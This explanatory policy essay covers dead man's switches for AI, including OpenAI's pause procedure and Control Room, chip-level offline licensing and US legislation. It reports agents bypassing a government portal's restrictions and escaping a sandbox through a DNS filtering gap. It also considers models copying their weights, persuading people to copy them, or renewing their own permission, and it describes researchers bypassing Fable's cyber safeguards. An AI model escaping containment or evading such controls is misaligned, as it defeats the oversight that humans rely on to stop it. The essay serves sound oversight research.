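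The author's "dead-switch" is a tripwire, because nothing happens until somebody identifies a listed incident, and that can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An audit that began when they heard would have started about three months late. Only the second half of the rule resembles a dead man's switch, since the company stays shut until an auditor finishes. For the whole rule to work that way, a government would have to halt any company that hadn't passed an audit in the past year. The author expects companies to refuse yearly audits, so the proposal gives up the feature that makes a dead man's switch useful in exchange for their agreement.

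One commenter said the switch was better than nothing but did not solve the underlying problem, and that a superintelligence could easily subvert it. The author agreed about superintelligence but said the switch was for the weaker models that come before it. Current AI can't hide all its deception, so a switch would probably fire before anyone deployed a system that could.

Another commenter worried that a handler with access to the switch might threaten to let the AI shut down unless it served his own interests, but thought this unlikely if several people had access and could report him. The author accepted that blackmail deserved some thought.

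The most serious objection was that a physical switch works only on the equipment it is attached to. Developers would have to keep the model off all other computers, stop it copying itself and stop it persuading a human to copy it. The commenter thought that anyone who could guarantee all this had probably solved the alignment problem (making AI reliably do what people intend) and no longer needed the switch. The author answered that a switch in one data centre might cut off 60% of the computing behind ChatGPT, which would instantly make the model dumber, and asked how it would copy its weights then. This isn't convincing, because a company normally runs many identical copies of a model, so losing 60% of the chips would mostly mean fewer copies, each as capable as before. The model could also have copied its weights before the timer ran out.

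### OpenAI's pause procedure

The nearest thing to a dead man's switch at a frontier developer resulted from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that its automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were to pause the training run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

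A tripwire starts this procedure, but after that it works like a dead man's switch. Staff have to stop the run if they are unsure or can't agree, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm was false. Axios reports that OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the rule would have stopped the attack before the breach, though the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

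The first public test went badly. On 20 September, an agent in a training environment without internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within 45 minutes of the agent getting out, about two hours earlier than they did.

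OpenAI had already told House Democrats that it was building an automated shutdown, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026), published at the start of that month. In November, OpenAI described the result, a central system called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that the software running a model checks whether a research job still has permission before giving it any more output. If the monitors or staff have marked the job for termination, the software withholds the output. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them.

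Control Room also stops jobs if it fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, because the software refuses every request until the service is back. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents this as deliberate. It is a real dead man's switch, but a machine renews it, about every half minute. If every engineer at OpenAI went home and Control Room kept working, the jobs would keep running unless a monitor flagged them.

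OpenAI published its current procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The procedure divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job automatically, without a 30-minute wait.

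That tripwire is simple because a model in research should never be online. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a connection to the outside world no longer means that something is wrong. OpenAI still monitors everything the model does, but the monitors have to tell bad behaviour from ordinary work, so a regular human renewal would add most here.

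The safety reviews don't provide a safeguard that acts unless people renew it. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a similar check for OpenAI's Astra model, a mandatory evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it. A model passes this check once, and its permission does not expire. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, comes closer. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before "continuing" any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. If a run paused by default until the documents were ready, and the documents expired after a while, OpenAI would have the operational version of this safeguard, and renewing it would require evidence. For now the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational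 north star".

### Waterfall and renewal by habit

When people must do something over and over, it becomes a habit, and they look for ways to avoid it. Railways have had this problem for much longer than AI companies, and the 2003 accident at Waterfall is the best-documented example of a dead man's switch that failed to trigger.

NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation, describes the crash of a morning train from Sydney to Port Kembla carrying 47 passengers and two crew. The driver very probably became incapacitated soon after leaving Waterfall station. The train kept accelerating at full power and overturned on a curve about two kilometres later, at roughly 117 km/h. The railway had two safeguards against an incapacitated driver, the dead man's pedal and the guard, and neither stopped the train.

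At Waterfall, the unconscious driver's slumped body held the pedal down, which is worse than renewal by reflex because nobody was renewing the signal at all. In a data centre, a script could have the same effect. A six-hour timer needs 1,460 resets a year, and an engineer who is tired of them can write a few lines of code to send the signal. A company that lets AI agents handle routine operations might also give them this task, and the model would then be renewing its own permission.

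The guard's failure is just as relevant, because a second person is the usual remedy for a weak switch. In *The Waterfall train accident*, McIntosh and Edkins (2007) count the working culture of drivers and guards among the causes, along with the poor design of the pedal. The official investigation also examined deliberate circumvention of the pedal system. A company could just as easily install a timer and never connect it, much as the train carried two data loggers that nobody had put into service. Without them, it was much harder to work out what had happened.

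Peter McInerney, who led the separate judicial inquiry, blamed a series of failings in the railway's management of safety, according to Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004). The pedal failed along with other safeguards, including the medical standards for drivers. This is a reason not to count on any dead man's switch to work when everything else has failed, since the neglect that weakens the other safeguards will probably weaken the switch too.

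### What a renewal should require

A train driver who presses the button on a railway alerter shows that he is awake, but he may not be looking at the track. A better renewal for AI would require evidence that somebody had looked at what the model was doing.

| What renewal requires | What it shows | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A constant signal | The equipment is working | A weight or a script keeps the signal going |
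| A button pressed on request | Somebody is awake and at the desk | Habit, or a stolen login |
| Two signatures | Two people were willing to continue | The second signs because the first did |
| Answers based on fresh logs and tests | Somebody has looked at the evidence | The evidence is incomplete or false |
| An outside auditor's approval | Somebody with less to gain has looked | The auditor sees only what the company provides |

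Two signatures help only if both people check what they sign. If each misses a given problem one time in ten, and they work independently, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if each signs without reading nine times in ten, both will do so 81% of the time, so the second signature adds very little.

Requiring a second signature also makes false trips more common, because either person can stop the run by being ill or asleep. If each signatory misses one renewal in a thousand, a six-hour timer will trip about 1.5 times a year with one signatory and about 2.9 times with two. A company can solve this by training five or six people and accepting signatures from any two of them. That also makes it harder for one disgruntled employee to extract concessions by threatening not to sign.

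Requiring evidence is the stronger remedy. At each renewal, the signatories might have to record which outside addresses the cluster had contacted since the previous renewal, how many alerts were still open, and how the model had done on a test chosen that day. They should take this information from systems the model can't alter. They could not renew if the logs were missing, so a model that interfered with its own monitoring would make a shutdown more likely. Signatories would soon fill in a fixed form out of habit too, which is a reason to vary the questions.

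Nobody can keep doing all this every six hours. A sensible arrangement would require a quick check every few hours that staff are present, and a full renewal with evidence every week or month. Failing either one could stop the run.

The company should also let the timer run out on purpose now and then, to confirm that the cluster stops. An agent was already online when OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown didn't work. A planned drill would have caused only a short interruption.

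### No law requires one yet

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not require a dead man's switch for AI, and neither do the three House bills from the summer of 2026. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model would keep running if the Department of Homeland Security and the company both did nothing. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates do the opposite of a dead man's switch, because they end a suspension rather than a permission.

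New York's disclosure statement, which large developers must keep current, is the closest in form to a dead man's switch, but it does not cover safety. The six-monthly updates to the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice have more substance, but if a company missed one, its model would stay on the market until the Commission decided to act.

Congress could bring the AI Kill Switch Act closer to a dead man's switch with a small amendment requiring the shutdown mechanism to stop a model's output whenever the mechanism itself fails. OpenAI says its research systems already work like this. Also requiring a person to renew the model's permission to run would be a much bigger step, and no frontier developer has announced that it does this voluntarily.

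## Dead man's switches built into AI chips

A timer on a data centre's power supply covers only that data centre, and the owner can remove it. A switch built into the chips would stay with them even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad.

An off-switch built into a chip could wait for an "off" signal, but Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to deliver one if nobody knows where the chip is, it has no internet connection and its owner has shielded it. If the chip instead needs a regular "on" signal to keep running, the owner has to forge a signal rather than block one to defeat the switch, and modern cryptography makes forgery extremely hard.

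In offline licensing, the "on" signal is a licence for a limited amount of work. The licence can arrive over a network or on a storage device carried in by hand.

### The 2024 proposals

In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American think tanks, published reports proposing offline licensing. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote the RAND report. Both reports were mainly concerned with export controls. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and a smuggled chip would be of little use if it stopped working when its licence ran out.

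CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares its proposed "operating licenses" to the product keys that unlock paid software. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module that would stop the chip from working unless it had a current licence and up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

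Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, according to CNAS, and some companies already sold hardware with licences of this kind. But manufacturers don't normally design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix that.

A licence could also depend on how the owner used the chips. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) reported for Wired that Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, suggested a developer might be able to deploy a model only if it had passed a particular safety evaluation. The regulator would then renew the licence based on evidence.

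### A firmware version for existing chips

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that might reach chips already in use within a year, as a firmware update. The regulator would issue a small file for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The chip would then halt, check its memory for another licence, and resume only if it found one.

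The chip also has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could load the same file for ever. Many chips have tiny fuses that burn permanently, but Petrie thinks only tens or hundreds of them may be spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one per licence, the average licence would have to cover about 18 days for the fuses to last five years. A regulator therefore couldn't require daily renewals over that period. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when it powers down.

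Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 chip already has the essential security features. Petrie acknowledged that owners could save up licences and keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. He also noted that a bug in one official firmware release could let some chips escape the scheme indefinitely, and that the design would not withstand a determined physical attack. He saw the design as a stopgap until chips with a hardware version arrived two to four years later.

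### How a licence proves that it is genuine

Both of Petrie's designs rely on digital signatures, which are numbers attached to messages. Only the signer can produce its signature, but anyone can check it. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to everybody.

An older scheme called RSA shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33 again. The remainder is 4, the original message. If somebody changed the message to 5, the check would still give 4, and the mismatch would expose the change.

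A forger could work out the private key in seconds with numbers this small, but real keys are so long that no existing computer could do it soon enough to be useful. The main version of Petrie's 2025 design uses a newer scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, which needs only a small circuit.

### The 2025 design, step by step

The newer design moves the check from firmware into the chip's own circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy is a "security block" that controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If enough blocks stop doing their part, the chip's results are useless. Petrie describes each block as a dead man's switch. It works like this:

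1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the part it controls does nothing.
2. A small circuit in the block generates a random number 128 bits long, called a nonce, which the block will use only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce with its private key and sends the signatures back as licences.
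5. The block checks the signature against its own nonce, using a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
7. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block halts the part it controls.

A thief can't reuse an old licence because it matches an old nonce. Owners can't easily stockpile licences, since the block has to generate the nonce before anyone can sign it. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so anyone who unplugs a chip and takes it elsewhere will find it locked.

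Each licence allows a fixed number of operations. If a licence normally lasts 12 hours, an owner could stretch it to five days by running the chip at a tenth of its speed, though the chip would do no more work in total. The switch therefore limits how much a chip can compute after its last licence, but not how long it can keep running.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 blocks

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, adding about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. This estimate excludes the circuits the chip would need to carry the nonces out and the licences back, but the overhead would still probably be small.

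Petrie then estimates how many licences the authorizer would issue, to show that a nonce is very unlikely to repeat. He assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years, and arrives at about 36 trillion. His footnote contains a slip. It multiplies by 1,000 blocks per chip, which gives only 3.65 trillion. His total fits the 10,000 blocks he uses for the chip's area:

10,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days = 36.5 trillion

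The slip doesn't affect the conclusion. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of 36.5 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10^25. With 3.65 trillion earlier nonces, the chance would be ten times smaller.

On the same figures, a million chips would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, which is too many for people to approve one at a time. Software would have to do the signing, and officials would decide only which owners or chips should receive licences. If the two engineers on a night shift stopped answering, their chips would keep running as long as the licences kept coming. The chips would stop if the authorizer refused, disappeared or lost contact with them. To make them stop when the engineers went silent too, the authorizer would have to make its approval depend on a signal from the engineers.

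### What an attacker would have to defeat

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie's design tries to reverse this. Suppose a tool could bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If each attempt were independent, it would bypass all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000. An attacker might not need to disable every block, but the tool would bypass even 5,000 on fewer than one chip in a hundred.

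The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with no government backing that has $1 billion to spend and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend at most $100,000 per chip. A more ambitious version of the design would also have to withstand a state that openly attacks chips in its possession and may have helped make them.

| Kind of attack | Petrie's answer |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A fresh nonce for every licence |
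| Routing work around the blocks | Checking the layout so that every path passes through several blocks |
| Disturbing the circuits so that they skip a check | Thousands of separate circuits, checks at random times, and detectors that reset the allowance |
| Physically editing the chip | Security circuits so close to the essential ones that an edit risks breaking both |
| Extracting a secret from the chip | Storing only the public key, which isn't secret |
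| Sabotage during design or manufacture | Auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several kinds of block, with different algorithms |

The last row matters most, because 10,000 identical blocks share any flaw in their design. A mathematical breakthrough against one signature scheme would defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in blocks that use other schemes, including some that a quantum computer could not break. A few blocks would use no cryptography and would instead compare parts of a long secret they already share with the authorizer. These blocks would need a new secret, or a new chip, once licences had revealed too much of the old secret.

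### Signing keys and secure sites

Anyone who steals the private key can issue unlimited licences, and the 10,000 blocks can't prevent it. The 2025 design builds the matching public key into the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it after a theft. The firmware version is weaker in most respects, but an update could install a new key. Petrie proposes giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft unlocks only one batch, and requiring several key-holders to sign together.

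Losing the key would be as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently when their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, but each backup gives attackers another place to steal the key from.

A broken network connection would cause false trips. Petrie would make each licence last several days, which gives staff time to restore the link or send the nonces by satellite. But a stolen cluster that stayed switched on could also keep running until its licence expired.

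Renewing licences poses another problem for the most secure data centres, whose operators want as little data as possible to leave the building. Each nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes. Network monitoring couldn't distinguish the nonces, which are random numbers, from encrypted model weights. But a thief who sent stolen data in place of nonces would leave those blocks without valid licences, so a large leak would soon show up as failing chips. A site could also limit leaks by fixing the exact size of each message. A company that had cut its training cluster off from the internet would still have to open a channel for the nonces or physically carry them out.

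In his 2025 design, Petrie deliberately leaves open who should decide whether a chip may run, though he mentions national regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement. In 2024 he had argued against letting chip manufacturers decide, because they might approve a licence to avoid the bad publicity of refusing it, but he thought they could deliver licences signed by a regulator. Not specifying who decides is a large omission, because a government that controlled the licences could switch off a foreign rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, if they used the same chips. Other countries would want to know who controlled the licences before buying the chips.

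### How long old chips would last

Building dead man's switches into new chips would leave existing chips without them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that data-centre chips already in circulation will keep working through a "substantial transition period", outside any system of hardware governance.

Suppose chip companies started work in January 2027 and took three years, which is within CNAS's range. The first chips with built-in switches would go on sale in January 2030. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip, chips without switches would still supply half of it in January 2031 and an eighth in January 2033. If each chip instead lasted five years, the last ones without switches would stay in use until the end of 2034. Forecasters who expect AI to surpass top human experts before 2030 would find this much too slow.

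A small share of the world's chips could still do a lot of harm. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If somebody connected them all and each performed 10^15 operations a second, they could carry out 10^26 operations, the American threshold for a frontier model, in under three days. They are probably scattered across many sites, though.

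A firmware update would be much faster, but owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require them to, or that manufacturers could make the update a condition of the warranty. He would also let officials consider whether an owner had installed it when that owner applied to buy more chips. None of these measures would influence smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply to buy chips, so the firmware version would bring law-abiding data centres into the system first.

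### Newer designs

Neither of Petrie's designs seems to have a public prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what engineers can already build, puts hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing in its "Requires R&D" category. It recommends early investment in licensing and in meters that count a chip's operations, since any scheme based on a computing threshold needs reliable counts.

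*Resourced Authority* (2026) adapts offline licensing to AI agents in everyday use. Each licence has a computing budget and an expiry date. People decide on new licences slowly, over a network, but the chip enforces the current one locally, so it never has to contact anyone in the middle of a task. The expiry date would prevent an owner from stretching a licence by running the chip slowly, but to enforce it, an offline chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

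*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to switching off whole chips, because some threats don't call for a complete halt and other work on the same system would stop too. It proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. This would suit a dead man's switch quite well, because a missed renewal could halve a chip's speed on the first day and stop it only on the third. A broken cable would then disrupt the owner's work much less.

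Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips, but newspapers call its Sentry platform a kill switch. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary. Sentry is a tripwire rather than a dead man's switch, because the agent can keep running without anyone renewing its permission.

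### What the law requires of chips

In American law, a "licence" for a chip already means permission to export it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it would consider some chip sales to China and Macau case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200. An export licence does not stop a chip from working once the buyer has it.

Congress is now considering location checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats these as separate from offline licensing, and the difference is important:

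| | Export licence | Location check | Licence to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Whether a company may ship the chip | Whether the chip is where it should be | Whether the chip may keep working |
| What happens if it is missing | Shipping the chip is illegal | Officials may investigate | The chip halts |
| Status in the United States | In force | In a pending defence bill | Proposed by researchers |

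One kind of location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes a thousandth of a second, the signal can have travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A late reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a slow network can cause the same delay as a long distance.

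The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered another for the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted a chip. The mechanism could be a timed signal, but it could also be a periodic inspection, or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for.

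The bill says that it does not direct the department to require anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says this "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording is weaker than that, because declining to require something doesn't ban it. But a department that wanted to impose licences to run would struggle to find the authority in this text. The bill also doesn't require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it leaves out chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't affect a frontier developer training a model in Texas.

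A failed check would lead to a report at most. The March version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the department to make companies tell it when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still held legally. The June text says only that the department's rule "may include" this requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also found that the main deadline had gone from 180 days to a year since the bill's first version. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill passed.

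The chip industry questions whether even location checks are practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Foster is right, checking a chip's location by timing a signal is much easier than building a lock that survives an attack by the chip's owner.

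*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. The defence bill introduced the following week includes language from all three, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act's location checks on exported chips will probably become law.

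## The case against compulsory switches

People can oppose compulsory switches even if they think AI is dangerous. Opponents argue that a switch creates a new danger, because whoever controls it, or steals control of it, can turn off machines that other people depend on. They also doubt that one country's switch would achieve much if developers elsewhere had none.

### A target for attackers

Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI, so an attacker who took over a switch could do great harm. The company argues that good security comes from several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a whole system. A hardwired switch would be a single point of failure that the owner couldn't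 remove.

Nvidia cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain the keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws, and the government's access made users distrust the chip. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. Dishonest owners could similarly evade a badly designed AI switch, while honest owners would still risk a shutdown.

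Much of Nvidia's statement concerns secret backdoors, and a licensing scheme doesn't have to be secret. CNAS proposed operating licences only for high-performance data-centre chips, which wouldn't affect most scanners and game consoles. But making the scheme public wouldn't remove the single point of failure, which in Petrie's chip design is the signing key.

Petrie's suggestion of several key-holders would help. Suppose five organisations each hold a share of the key and any three can sign together. If each has a 5% chance of a break-in, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that a thief gets three shares is about 1 in 860. The scheme would still work if a fire destroyed two shares. The break-ins might not be independent, though, since all five organisations could be using the same faulty software.

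According to a news summary on Slashdot, supporters of renewable chip licences accept that remote cut-offs carry risks. The summary's examples include criminals attacking a badly built switch. Nvidia's objection is a good reason to keep switches out of ordinary computers, and to make sure any scheme for AI chips withstands attacks by independent testers before a law requires it.

### Buyers who fear a foreign switch

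An older argument, about trade, appears in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Daniel Castro's 2024 response to the RAND and CNAS reports for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro accepted that offline licensing might let the US government disable smuggled chips, as its designers intended, but argued that honest buyers would know it could disable theirs too.

Castro thinks even close allies would dislike the switches, and he accuses American officials of a double standard. They worry that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports, yet they were considering a similar power over other countries' computers. The switches would also make American chips more expensive without making them more useful to customers, while China was already developing its own chips.

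Even the suspicion of a kill switch can cause trouble. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sells there, and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia published a denial days later (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*). Since China objected to a switch that Nvidia says doesn't exist, it would probably not buy chips that openly had one.

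Supporters can answer that some hardware limits would make exports easier. The RAND report also proposed a "fixed set", which lets a chip communicate only with chips on an approved list, or only below a certain speed. American companies could then sell small clusters abroad with less fear that buyers would combine them into a supercomputer. Castro calls the fixed set "significantly less controversial". It isn't a dead man's switch, because it doesn't need to be renewed, and a foreign government couldn't use it to turn off a hospital's computers.

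The objection is strong against a true licence to run, as long as one government controls the licences. Shared international control might reassure buyers, but no institution exists to exercise it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Opponents also fear that a government would use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or to help that company's rivals. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current system for frontier models. By October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The administration had already shown in June that it could do a lot without published rules.

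On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable was for everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The US government had seen Fable before its release and helped test its safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if the person was in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. He gave no reason but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

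Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

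### What the government feared

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had uncovered only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts "murky".

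Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own analysis.

The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways round its safeguards. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

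### Whether using a model exports anything

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two provisions he cited. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a licence rule for every foreigner in the world "without precedent".

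The more basic problem is that users of Fable never receive the model. They send prompts and get replies, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated similar remote use of software as outside export control. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

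Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. Access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. The essay finds a close parallel in ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some replies might themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed for a cyberattack. The essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular replies.

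On 18 June, House members asked the department to identify its legal authority and say whether it had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada who had lost access, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court very little time to consider the case.

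### What each side concluded

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. Other agencies had not reviewed it, and he said the law did not require them to. When a member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal", as S&P Global (2026) reported. For the administration, the episode showed that a voluntary system could work if companies knew what might happen if they refused to cooperate.

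Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Critics also had reason to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

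That suspicion now looks weaker, because two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the White House was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, although an official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

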